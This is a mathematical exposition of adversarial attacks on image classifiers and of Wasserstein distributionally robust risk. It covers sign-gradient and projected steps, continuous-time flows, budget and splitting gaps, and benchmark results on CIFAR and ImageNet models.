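The fast gradient sign method measures the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any coordinate, $\|x - x'\|_\infty$. A radius $\varepsilon$ therefore limits the change to each pixel separately. (This is separate from the $\infty$ in $W_\infty$, which works with any measure of the length of a single move.) Near $x$, the loss after a change $\delta$ is approximately $\ell(x) + \sum_j g_j \delta_j$, where $g = \nabla \ell(x)$. Each coordinate adds its own term to this sum, so the best choice is $\delta_j = \varepsilon$ where $g_j$ is positive and $\delta_j = -\varepsilon$ where it is negative. This gives

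$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x)).$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_j |g_j|$, so it can be large for an image with 3,072 coordinates even if no single pixel matters much.

*Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) explains that the step was originally motivated by a linear model. For a linear loss, the linear approximation is exact, and the step reaches the corner of the cube of allowed inputs where the loss is highest. For other losses, the step is only as good as the linear approximation at distance $\varepsilon$. Under Euclidean distance, the same reasoning gives a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient, $x' = x + \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$.

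### Several steps and a projection

The multi-step version recomputes the gradient along the way. It starts at $x_0 = x$ and repeats three operations with a step size $\tau$, usually smaller than $\varepsilon$:

1. **Gradient:** compute $g_k = \nabla \ell(x_k)$.
2. **Step:** set $u_k = x_k + \tau\, \operatorname{sign}(g_k)$.
3. **Projection:** let $x_{k+1}$ be the closest point to $u_k$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$.

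Under the largest-change distance, the projection clips each coordinate of $u_k$ to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Implementations also clip pixels to their valid range. Under Euclidean distance, the projection shortens the total displacement to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer than that. Most papers call the procedure projected gradient descent, although the attack increases the loss.

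A loss with two input coordinates shows why recomputing the gradient helps. Take $\ell(x) = x_1 - 0.2\,x_2 + x_1 x_2$ up to a constant, with a data point at the origin and $\varepsilon = 1$. The gradient is $(1 + x_2,\; x_1 - 0.2)$. At the origin it is $(1, -0.2)$, so a single sign step goes to $(1, -1)$, where the loss is 0.2. With $\tau = 0.25$, the multi-step method proceeds as follows.

| Step | Gradient | After the step | After projection | Loss |
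|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.2) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.05) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (1, 0.3) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (1.25, 0.55) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1.40 |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.8) | (1.25, 0.75) | (1, 0.75) | 1.60 |
| 6 | (1.75, 0.8) | (1.25, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.80 |

Lowering $x_2$ raises the loss only while $x_1$ is below 0.2. The multi-step method corrects the direction at its second step and ends at the corner with the largest loss in the square. Its search gap is zero, compared with 1.6 for the single step.

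The effect is also large for real networks. In *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, accuracy was 55.63% under a one-step attack from a random start and 45.09% under 100 projected steps. With a limit of 16/255, accuracy was 38.80% and 14.59%, respectively. The difference grew with the radius, as we would expect if the linear approximation gets worse further from the image.

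The step uses the sign of the gradient because ordinary gradient steps are typically too small, according to *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019). For example, if a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the factor $1 - 0.999$ makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss tiny. Taking the sign removes this factor, so a confident prediction doesn't slow the attack down. Removing it is harmless when the radius is fixed, because moving further within that radius carries no penalty.

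### From steps to a map

With a fixed start, step size and number of steps $K$, the procedure sends each data point to exactly one destination, which we write $T_K(x)$. It is a composition of $K$ simple maps, but each of them needs two inputs because the projection depends on the original point as well as the current one. Let

$$F(x_0, x) = \big(x_0,\; \Pi_{x_0}(x + \tau\, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x)))\big),$$

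where $\Pi_{x_0}$ is the projection to within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$. Applying $F$ to the pair $(x, x)$ $K$ times gives a pair whose second entry is $T_K(x)$. If we dropped the first entry and centred each projection on the current point, the limit would no longer apply to the total displacement, and the point could drift as far as $K\tau$.

If a training batch is a random sample from $P$, applying $T_K$ to every example gives, by definition, a random sample from the pushforward $T_{K\#}P$. The average loss on the perturbed batch is then an unbiased estimate of the attained risk, so training never has to represent $T_{K\#}P$ explicitly. Because $T_K$ depends on the model's parameters, each parameter update changes the distribution from which the next perturbed batch comes.

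When the gradient is continuous, the map computed by a multi-step attack is measurable because it is a composition of measurable functions, including the sign function and the projection. Showing that the optimal map is measurable required a selection theorem.

Two common features of training can prevent the attack from being a function of the image alone. If the attack starts from a random point near the image, the same image can lead to different perturbed images. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over the batch, so the gradient for one image depends on the others. The attack is then a map of the whole batch, unless it keeps the mean and variance fixed.

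### Gradient ascent with a penalty

The penalised problem has no radius, so it needs no projection. For a data point $z$, the objective is $\ell(z') - \lambda\|z' - z\|^2$ with Euclidean distance, and gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ is

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \eta\big(\nabla \ell(z_k) - 2\lambda (z_k - z)\big), \qquad z_0 = z.$$

The first term moves the point towards higher loss, and the second pulls it back in proportion to how far it has moved. Sinha and colleagues run this ascent from each sampled training example, then update the model on the perturbed example. In their implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is similar to other adversarial training procedures. The size of the gradient determines how far the point can move before the penalty grows faster than the loss, so replacing the gradient with its sign would change the solution.

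Whether the ascent finds the best destination depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz with constant $L$, so that $\|\nabla \ell(u) - \nabla \ell(v)\| \le L\|u - v\|$ for all inputs $u$ and $v$. Write $\phi(u)$ for the penalised objective at $u$. The loss can exceed its linear approximation by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|v - u\|^2$, and the penalty subtracts exactly $\lambda\|v - u\|^2$ beyond its own linear part. Together these give

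$$\phi(v) \le \phi(u) + \langle \nabla \phi(u), v - u \rangle - \Big(\lambda - \frac{L}{2}\Big)\|v - u\|^2.$$

If $\lambda > L/2$, the objective is strongly concave. The inequality shows that a point $u$ where the gradient is zero has a strictly higher value than every other point. Exactly one such point exists, and it is the global maximum. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as a penalty of at least $L$ because they normalise the transport cost to have half the curvature of squared distance.

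The speed of convergence is easiest to see with $\eta = 1/(2\lambda)$. The recursion then simplifies to

$$z_{k+1} = z + \frac{1}{2\lambda} \nabla \ell(z_k).$$

This is the first-order condition for a penalised worst case, turned into an update rule. The best destination $z^*$ satisfies the same equation with $z^*$ on both sides. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\|z_{k+1} - z^*\| = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\nabla \ell(z_k) - \nabla \ell(z^*)\| \le \frac{L}{2\lambda}\|z_k - z^*\|.$$

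The factor $L/(2\lambda)$ is below 1 exactly when $\lambda > L/2$. Each step therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error, and a larger penalty speeds up convergence.

For the quadratic loss $\ell(z) = z^2/2$ with $\lambda = 1$, the gradient is $z$ and $L = 1$, so the condition holds. The step size $1/(2\lambda)$ is 0.5, and the update is $z_{k+1} = z + z_k/2$.

| Steps $K$ | $T_K(z)$ | Loss | Penalty | Penalised value | Search gap |
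|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $z$ | $0.5z^2$ | 0 | $0.5z^2$ | $0.5z^2$ |
| 1 | $1.5z$ | $1.125z^2$ | $0.25z^2$ | $0.875z^2$ | $0.125z^2$ |
| 2 | $1.75z$ | $1.531z^2$ | $0.563z^2$ | $0.969z^2$ | $0.031z^2$ |
| 3 | $1.875z$ | $1.758z^2$ | $0.766z^2$ | $0.992z^2$ | $0.008z^2$ |
| Limit | $2z$ | $2z^2$ | $z^2$ | $z^2$ | 0 |

In general, $T_K(z) = (2 - 2^{-K})z$. Each step halves the distance to $2z$ and divides the search gap by four, because the gap is proportional to the square of that distance. For the training set with points 1 and 3, three steps give a pushforward with weight 1/2 on each of 1.875 and 5.625. The penalised value of this pushforward is 4.96, compared with a penalised risk of 5.

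Other step sizes also work for this loss. Each step multiplies the difference from $2z$ by $1 - \eta$, so $\eta = 1$ reaches the answer in one step, values between 1 and 2 overshoot but still converge, and values above 2 diverge. For a general loss that meets the condition, any $\eta$ below $2/(2\lambda + L)$ is safe.

The Lipschitz assumption excludes networks with ReLU activations, because their gradient jumps where a unit switches on and no finite $L$ exists. Sinha and colleagues recommend smoother activations such as sigmoids or exponential linear units. They also suggest checking concavity approximately by computing second derivatives at each training point. If $\lambda$ is at or below $L/2$, the objective may have several local maxima, and the ascent can end at one that is not the global maximum.

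### Letting the step size go to zero

Splitting an attack into more and smaller steps brings it closer to a continuous path. For the penalised ascent, this path solves the differential equation

$$\frac{dz_t}{dt} = \nabla \ell(z_t) - 2\lambda(z_t - z),$$

which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use to define a map for every stopping time $t$. In the quadratic example the right side is $2z - z_t$, and the solution is $z_t = (2 - e^{-t})z$. The path never quite reaches $2z$, but the search gap falls as $e^{-2t}z^2/2$.

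Sign steps lead to a different kind of path. Weigand and colleagues describe it by the rule

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} \in \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\|v\|_\infty \le 1} \langle \nabla \ell(x_t), v \rangle.$$

At every moment, the point moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest, with no coordinate moving faster than speed 1. Each coordinate with a nonzero gradient entry therefore moves at speed 1 in the direction of that entry's sign, and the loss rises at rate $\|\nabla \ell(x_t)\|_1$, the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Such a path is called a curve of maximal slope. By time $t$, no coordinate has moved more than $t$, so stopping at time $\varepsilon$ keeps the point within the allowed radius. The fast gradient sign method approximates the path with a single straight move of duration $\varepsilon$.

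Weigand and colleagues proved that, if the loss is continuously differentiable and its gradient is Lipschitz, the sign iterates converge up to subsequences to a curve of this kind as the step size goes to zero. For a total time $S$, the iterates converge along some infinite subsequence of the step sizes $S, S/2, S/3, \dots$, but another subsequence could have a different limit because the curve may not be unique. In their example, the loss is $x_1$ and the start is the origin, so the paths $(t, 0)$ and $(t, t)$ both raise the loss at the maximum rate because the second coordinate does not affect it. When the curve is unique, the iterates converge to it along the whole sequence of step sizes.

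Up to time $\varepsilon$, the iterates cannot leave the allowed region, and the theorem covers other norms if the steps and the radius use the same norm. After that, the projection matters, and the proof covers only the largest-change distance. For this distance, a sign step followed by clipping reaches the best point for the linearised loss within $\tau$ of the current point and $\varepsilon$ of the start. This fails for Euclidean distance. Suppose a point lies on the edge of a disc and the gradient points outwards at 45 degrees to the edge. A short step of length $\tau$ followed by projection moves the point about $0.71\tau$ along the edge, but the best point is $\tau$ away.

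The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and ReLU networks again fall outside it. Weigand and colleagues tested networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth alternative, on a small example, classifying points in the plane that form two half-moons. They compared sign steps with a scheme that searches for the best point within $\tau$ at each step, using 50 starting points for each step size. The difference shrank towards zero for both networks, but faster for GELU. This is encouraging for ReLU networks, although the experiment compares two discrete methods in two dimensions and doesn't measure how far either is from the continuous path.

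Even an exactly computed path need not lead to the largest loss. Take one input coordinate, a data point at 0, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\ell(x) = x^2 + x^3/2 - x/10$. The slope is $-0.1$ at 0 and stays negative down to $-1$, so the path goes left until it reaches the limit at $-1$, where the loss is 0.6. At $x = 1$ the loss is 1.4. Smaller steps can't reduce this search gap of 0.8. A path can also stop before the limit if it meets a local maximum. Sign steps of a fixed size usually jump back and forth around that maximum, because they don't shrink with the gradient.

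### The matching flow of distributions

If every data point follows its own path, the distribution of the data changes continuously too. Let $P_t$ be the distribution at time $t$, starting from $P_0 = P$, and let $v_t(x)$ be the velocity of the mass at $x$. The continuity equation describes the change:

$$\partial_t P_t + \nabla \cdot (P_t v_t) = 0.$$

It states that mass moves from place to place without appearing or vanishing.

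Weigand and colleagues asked which flows raise the expected loss fastest when $W_\infty$ measures the distance between distributions and mass cannot change its label. They proved that, up to time $\varepsilon$, a flow of distributions is a curve of maximal slope exactly when almost every individual path is one. Coordinating the points therefore brings no advantage, as in the exact $W_\infty$ result. The theorem assumes bounded data and a continuously differentiable loss. They expect the same description to hold for a flow that continues after time $\varepsilon$ with a limit on every point, but have not proved it.

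This flow is slightly more general than a map, because mass from one data point may follow several paths where several velocities are equally good. The sign attack avoids this by using the convention $\operatorname{sign}(0) = 0$.

Under $W_2$ the fastest flow is different, because the speed limit then applies to the mean squared speed over all points. Maximising $\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\langle \nabla \ell(X), v(X) \rangle]$ with a limit on $\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\|v(X)\|^2]$ makes the velocity proportional to the gradient. Points with steep losses therefore move faster, using speed that points on flat ground do not need. With a suitable choice of time scale the flow is

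$$\partial_t P_t = -\nabla \cdot (P_t \nabla \ell), \qquad \frac{dx_t}{dt} = \nabla \ell(x_t).$$

For the quadratic loss, the flow moves each data point $z$ to $e^t z$ by time $t$. It reaches $W_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ from the data when $e^t = 1 + \varepsilon/\sqrt m$, with $m = \mathbb{E}_P[Z^2]$ as before. At that time, the flow map equals the exact worst-case map for the $W_2$ ball.

Zheng and colleagues based an attack on $W_2$ flows six years before the work of Weigand and colleagues. In one theorem, they identify the distribution at the end of such a flow with the maximiser in a $W_2$ ball, which is correct for the quadratic loss but not in general. In the cubic example, the $W_2$ flow also moves the data point from 0 to $-1$, although moving it to 1 uses the same budget and gives more than twice the loss. Weigand and colleagues describe the endpoint as an approximation to the maximiser,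 which seems right to us.

The objective of Zheng and colleagues adds a second term to the expected loss:

$$E(Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)] + c\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p), \qquad p(x) \propto e^{-\ell(x)}.$$

The density $p$ is high where the loss is low, and the Kullback–Leibler term rewards distributions that differ from it. Because of this term, each point's update depends on the other points. In one version of the attack, the direction for each image combines its own gradient, a similarity-weighted average of the gradients of the other images in a batch of 100 to 200, and a term that pushes similar images apart. The attack then takes the sign of the result and clips it, as in the ordinary multi-step method. If $c = 0$ or the batch contains a single image, the attack is identical to that method.

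A second version replaces the continuous flow with a sequence of small problems, each maximising $E(Q) - W_2^2(Q, Q_{k-1})/(2h)$, where $Q_{k-1}$ is the previous distribution. For $c = 0$ this is the penalised problem around $Q_{k-1}$ with $\lambda = 1/(2h)$, so the concavity condition holds whenever $h < 1/L$, which makes each small problem easy to solve. But because the penalty measures distance from the previous distribution rather than from the original data, solving every small problem exactly still doesn't solve the penalised problem around the data.

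Zheng and colleagues compared their attack with projected gradient descent on adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their attack reduced accuracy to 88.79% and projected gradient descent reduced it to 89.49%, with 50 random starts and a limit of 0.3 per pixel. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, the accuracies were 65.70% and 68.54%, with ten starts and a limit of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, they were 44.98% and 45.09%, with one run and a limit of 8/255.

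Both attacks keep every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so neither can exceed the pointwise adversarial risk. The improvement must therefore come from a better search, which means projected gradient descent had a search gap of at least 0.70 percentage points on MNIST and 2.84 on Fashion-MNIST. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the gain on CIFAR-10 was small because a limited set of images poorly represents the distribution of such complex data. It is unclear whether the distributional objective itself helped on the other data sets, since any change of direction that leads some images away from poor local maxima could have a similar effect.

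## What is lost on finite data: shared budgets and divided probability mass

For finite $p$, the worst-case distribution can produce a higher loss than even a perfect search within distance $\varepsilon$ of every data point. It can move some points farther than $\varepsilon$ by moving others less, which leaves a budget gap, and it can divide a point's probability mass between locations, which leaves a splitting gap. The worst case never needs to divide more than one data point, so on a large data set nearly all of the extra loss comes from the unequal moves.

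### Classification error as a knapsack problem

The dual formula for a fixed radius shows how the budget is divided among the data points in the worst case. The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ penalises movement at the same rate for every point, and each point $z_i$ moves to a $z'$ that maximises $\ell(z') - \lambda^* d(z', z_i)^p$. Points where the loss rises steeply therefore move further than points where it is nearly flat. For $p = 2$ and a small radius, the distance moved is roughly proportional to the length of the gradient.

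The contrast between points is sharpest for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a correct one. A correctly classified point either moves all the way to the decision boundary or stays where it is, because a shorter move uses up budget and changes nothing. Let $d_i$ be the distance from $z_i$ to the nearest misclassified input with the same label, and let $v_i$ be the mass that moves there. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, showed that the worst-case error is the value of

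$$\max_{v} \sum_{i=1}^n v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le v_i \le \frac1n, \quad \sum_{i=1}^n d_i^p\, v_i \le \varepsilon^p.$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which we fill a bag of limited capacity with items of different sizes and may cut an item to make it fit. The solution is to move the points greedily, in order of increasing distance, until the budget runs out, which usually leaves the last point's probability mass only partly moved.

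In an example with $p = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, four data points lie at distances 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 3 from the decision boundary. Each point has weight 1/4, so the distances moved can total at most $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. Moving the two nearest points to the boundary uses 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is enough to move 40% of the third point's mass, so the DRO error is $(1 + 1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.60$. A map must move each point whole, and moving any three would exceed the budget, so the highest error a map can reach is 0.50. If each point can move at most 0.25, only the nearest can reach the boundary, and the error is 0.25. The splitting gap is therefore $0.60 - 0.50 = 0.10$, and the budget gap is $0.50 - 0.25 = 0.25$.

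We can check the first number with the dual formula. For this loss it reads

$$\text{DRO error} = \inf_{\lambda > 0} \Big\{ \lambda \varepsilon^p + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda d_i^p) \Big\}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the dual objective is $0.25 + (0.8 + 0.6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.60$. At this $\lambda$, moving the third point and leaving it in place give the same value, which is why its probability mass can be split between the two positions.

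Changing $p$ changes how much of the budget a long move uses relative to a short one. The errors for the same four points and radius are as follows.

| $p$ | DRO error | Best map, average budget | Pointwise adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.387 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ∞ | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The pointwise adversarial risk depends only on how many distances are at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a second classifier has distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Its pointwise adversarial risk at radius 0.25 is also 0.25, but with $p = 1$ the budget is now enough to move three whole points and two thirds of the fourth, so the DRO error is 0.92. If all four distances were 0.26, the pointwise adversarial risk would be zero and the DRO error 0.96.

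Ho-Nguyen and Wright express the DRO error in terms of conditional value-at-risk, a quantity from finance that averages the worst outcomes up to a chosen share. For $p = 1$, the DRO error is at most $\rho$ exactly when $\rho$ times the average distance of the closest share $\rho$ of the data is at least $\varepsilon$. In the first example, the closest 60% of the mass has an average distance of 0.417, and $0.6 \times 0.417 = 0.25$.

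### Dividing a single data point

With a single data point, the budget is not shared, so any difference between a map and the worst case must come from dividing that point's probability mass. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a version of the earlier example with a data point at 0, the loss $\ell(z) = \max(0, z - 1)$ and a $W_1$ ball. Inputs may now be any number up to 2, and $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 2.

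Moving a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the mass to the point 2 uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of $\varepsilon/2$. No plan can do better, because the loss at any allowed $z$ is at most $|z|/2$ and the average of $|z|$ is at most $\varepsilon$. A map again gives an expected loss of at most $\max(0, \varepsilon - 1)$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the best plan gives 0.5 and the best map gives 0, so the splitting gap is half the largest possible loss.

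The map does badly here because the first unit of distance does not increase the loss. For a single data point, let $g(c)$ be the largest loss at any point whose distance from it, raised to the power $p$, is at most $c$. A map attains $g(\varepsilon^p)$. A plan can divide the mass and move one part farther than another, so it attains a weighted average of values of $g$. The largest such average within the budget $\varepsilon^p$ is the value at $\varepsilon^p$ of the smallest concave function that lies on or above $g$. Dividing the mass helps wherever $g$ is below that function. This is typical of the 0-1 loss, for which $g$ stays at 0 until $c$ is large enough to reach the decision boundary and then jumps to 1.

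If the loss is concave in the input, dividing a point's mass never raises the worst-case risk. When a plan sends the mass to two destinations, all of it can go to their weighted average instead. The loss there is at least the weighted average of the two losses, and the move uses no more of the budget because $d^p$ is convex for distances that come from a norm. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove that maps reach the DRO risk under these conditions for any data distribution, provided that the set of possible inputs is convex. A gap can remain between a shared budget and a separate limit on each point. For data points at $-1$ and $1$, the concave loss $\min(z, 0)$, and $p = 1$ with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, moving the first point to 0 and leaving the second alone gives an expected loss of 0, while a limit of 0.5 on each point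 gives $-0.25$. Neural network losses are not concave in general, so in practice neither this gap nor the one from dividing mass is zero by default.

### At most one divided point

The worst case for the four data points had five locations, because only the third point split. Gao and Kleywegt show that this is the general pattern. Whenever a worst-case distribution exists for $n$ data points, there is one of the form

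$$Q^* = \frac1n \sum_{i \ne i_0} \delta_{z_i^*} + \frac{q}{n}\, \delta_{\underline z} + \frac{1-q}{n}\, \delta_{\overline z},$$

where $\delta_z$ is a unit mass at $z$ and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. Every data point except $i_0$ moves as a whole to a single destination $z_i^*$, and the mass of $i_0$ goes to two destinations, $\underline z$ and $\overline z$. All of these are best destinations at the same price $\lambda^*$. The support, meaning the set of locations with positive mass, has at most $n + 1$ points.

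This follows from the dual formula. Assume that the set of possible inputs is closed and bounded, as it is for images, so that best destinations exist. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, some data points may have several best destinations. If every point moves to its nearest one, the average transport cost is at most $\varepsilon^p$, since otherwise a slightly larger multiplier would lower the dual objective. If every point moves to its furthest one and $\lambda^*$ is positive, the average transport cost is at least $\varepsilon^p$, since otherwise a slightly smaller multiplier would lower the dual objective.

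Now switch the points one at a time from the nearest destination to the furthest. The average cost starts at or below the budget and ends at or above it, so it reaches the budget while one particular point is switching. That point is $i_0$, and moving the right share of its mass uses the budget exactly. Because all the mass sits at best destinations, the expected loss minus $\lambda^*\varepsilon^p$ equals the average of the pointwise maxima in the dual formula. The expected loss is therefore the DRO risk. (If $\lambda^* = 0$, the nearest destinations already attain it and no point needs to split.)

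The 2019 survey by Kuhn and colleagues describes how successive results reduced the number of locations needed. An early result for bounded continuous losses used $n + 3$ locations, a later one used $n + 2$, and Gao and Kleywegt's uses $n + 1$. The number cannot be reduced to $n$ in general, because the example with one data point requires two locations.

### How the two gaps depend on the size of the data set

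The form of $Q^*$ gives a bound on the splitting gap. Start from $Q^*$ and send all the mass of $i_0$ to the nearer of its two destinations. The result is the pushforward of the data under a map, and its average cost is no higher than before, so the map is within budget. The only loss we give up is on the part of $i_0$ that would have gone further, which has mass at most $1/n$. If the loss always lies in an interval of length $B$, then

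$$0 \le \text{splitting gap} \le \frac{B}{n}.$$

For the 0-1 loss, $B = 1$, so with 50,000 training images the splitting gap is at most 0.002 percentage points. Cross-entropy is unbounded above in general, but for a fixed network with continuous layers it is bounded on the set of valid images, and $B$ is its range on that set.

Piat, Fadili and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, quote a bound of the same order from earlier work. They also point out the drawback that a shared budget couples all the data points, so finding the best map is a single joint problem in all $n$ positions.

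The bound cannot improve by more than a constant factor. In the four-point example with $p = 1$, moving the nearest point completely requires $\varepsilon = 0.2/4 = 0.05$, so below that radius every allowed map has an error of zero. The worst-case distribution moves part of that point's mass, and its error is $\varepsilon/0.2$, which comes arbitrarily close to $1/4 = 1/n$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.05. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove more generally that, for a small enough radius, the DRO error is the ordinary error plus $\varepsilon$ divided by the smallest distance among correctly classified points. With equal weights, this formula holds as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most that distance divided by $n$, so on a large data set dividing mass accounts for the whole increase only at tiny radii.

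The budget gap need not shrink. Suppose a data set has the same number of points at distances 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 3, with $p = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$ as before.

| Data points $n$ | DRO error | Best map, average budget | Pointwise adversarial risk | Bound $1/n$ on the splitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.583 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
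| 20 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.25 | 0.050 |

With 20 points, the budget is exactly enough to move two of the five points at distance 1, so there is no splitting gap. The splitting gap can reappear at larger $n$, but it stays below $1/n$, while the budget gap approaches 0.35.

We can reduce the splitting gap on a small data set by replacing each data point with $K$ copies of weight $1/(nK)$ and letting the copies move separately. By the same reasoning, the bound then falls to $B/(nK)$. Gao and Kleywegt prove that robust optimisation problems, which perturb individual points, can approximate the DRO problem on finite data to any accuracy. Copying does not reduce the budget gap if every copy keeps its own limit of $\varepsilon$, because all copies of a point then have the same worst destination.

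If the loss is Lipschitz with constant $L$, a smaller radius limits the budget gap. Kuhn and colleagues explain in their survey that the DRO risk then exceeds the ordinary risk by at most $L\varepsilon$, for every $p$. The pointwise adversarial risk is at least the ordinary risk, so the splitting and budget gaps sum to at most $L\varepsilon$. Piat and colleagues use a bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ to justify solving the pointwise problem instead of the DRO problem when the radius is small. This guarantee seems weak to us for classifiers, because a neural network's loss can have a very large $L$ and the 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz. If every data point is at distance $1.04\varepsilon$ from the boundary, the DRO error for $p = 1$ is 0.96 and the pointwise adversarial risk is zero, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

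### Attacks with a shared budget on image classifiers

How large the budget gap is in practice depends on how the distances to the decision boundary vary between images. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, measured the effect with an attack in two stages. In the first stage, ordinary attack algorithms propose a finite set $C_i$ of candidate destinations for each image $z_i$, always including the image itself. In the second stage, a linear programme decides how much mass $w_{i,c}$ goes from image $i$ to candidate $c$:

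$$\max_{w \ge 0} \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{c \in C_i} w_{i,c}\, \ell(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \in C_i} w_{i,c} = \frac1n \ \text{ for each } i, \quad \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{c \in C_i} d(z_i, c)^p\, w_{i,c} \le \varepsilon^p.$$

There is one equation per image and one budget constraint, so a solution at a corner of the feasible set has at most $n + 1$ positive weights. The $n + 1$ rule therefore also applies when the destinations come from a finite list. At $p = \infty$ the programme may use only candidates within $\varepsilon$ of the image, and it moves all of each image's mass to the worst of these. The result is a lower bound on the DRO risk, because destinations outside the list might raise the risk further. Le and colleagues used the 0-1 loss, partly because they prove that worst-case cross-entropy can rank two models in the opposite order.

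They also designed a search for nearby errors. For each of the few most likely wrong classes, it takes gradient steps that raise that class's score relative to the correct one, stopping at the first misclassified input. It then repeatedly halves the segment between the last correctly classified input and the first misclassified one to get close to the boundary, and keeps the nearest error found across these classes. With up to 16 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$, the search can reach as far as $4\varepsilon$ from the image.

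Le and colleagues tested 18 classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of models for robustness tests. Ten classify images from CIFAR-10, four from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and four from ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They used all 10,000 test images from each CIFAR data set and 5,000 images from ImageNet. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for CIFAR and $4/255$ for ImageNet.

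One of the CIFAR-10 models, an 18-layer convolutional network called ResNet-18, classified 84.59% of unperturbed images correctly. Its accuracy after the linear programme depended on $p$ and on the source of the candidates.

| Source of candidates | $p = \infty$ | $p = 2$ | $p = 1$ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 55.54% | 34.96% | 18.93% | 104 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 56.01% | 32.74% | 17.31% | 2 |
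| Wasserstein gradient attack | 62.28% | 31.42% | 18.39% | 5 |
| Search for nearby errors | 58.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% | 4 |

The minimum-margin attack optimises the difference between the scores of the correct class and its rivals. The Wasserstein gradient attack, by Bai and colleagues, adapts projected gradient descent to Wasserstein balls. AutoAttack was the strongest source at $p = \infty$, where all errors within $\varepsilon$ are equally useful. At finite $p$, the search for nearby errors did best, because an error closer to the original image leaves more of the shared budget for other images.

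At $p = 2$ the DRO error is at least 74.81%. Dividing mass can account for at most 0.01 percentage points of this, because each of the 10,000 images has a weight of 1/10,000. AutoAttack found a pointwise error of 44.46%. If it missed few images, the budget gap is at least about 30 points at $p = 2$, and the same calculation gives about 43 points at $p = 1$. Attacks give only lower bounds on the pointwise risk, so the gap could be smaller, but AutoAttack would have to have missed a great many errors.

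The extra budget comes from images that the attack doesn't move. At $p = 2$, the model misclassifies 15.41% of the images before any change, and another 25.19% remain correct at the end. The attack can therefore use the whole budget on the other 59.40%, which allows a root-mean-square move of $(8/255)/\sqrt{0.594}$, or about 10.4/255. This is less than a third larger than 8/255, but it is enough to cause all these additional errors if the attack can choose which images to move and how far.

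Le and colleagues also compared the linear programme with the usual procedure, which sends each image's full mass to the one point that an attack returns. For the Wasserstein gradient attack at $p = 2$, the usual procedure reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 46.71%, while optimised weights reduced it to 31.42%. This 15-point difference is almost entirely a search gap, since both attacks have the same average budget and the one-point attack missed a map within it. Dividing mass contributes little, because at most one image needs to split in the optimised solution.

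The comparison also does not isolate the effect of better weights. The optimised attack could choose among outputs computed at budgets of $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$, as well as points closer to the boundary found by 12 rounds of halving. The one-point attack used only outputs at $\varepsilon$. In a separate test, Le and colleagues found that adding the points from halving lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, depending on the attack and the data set.

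At $p = \infty$, the two procedures differed by at most 0.06 points wherever both results were available, which is consistent with the exact $W_\infty$ result.

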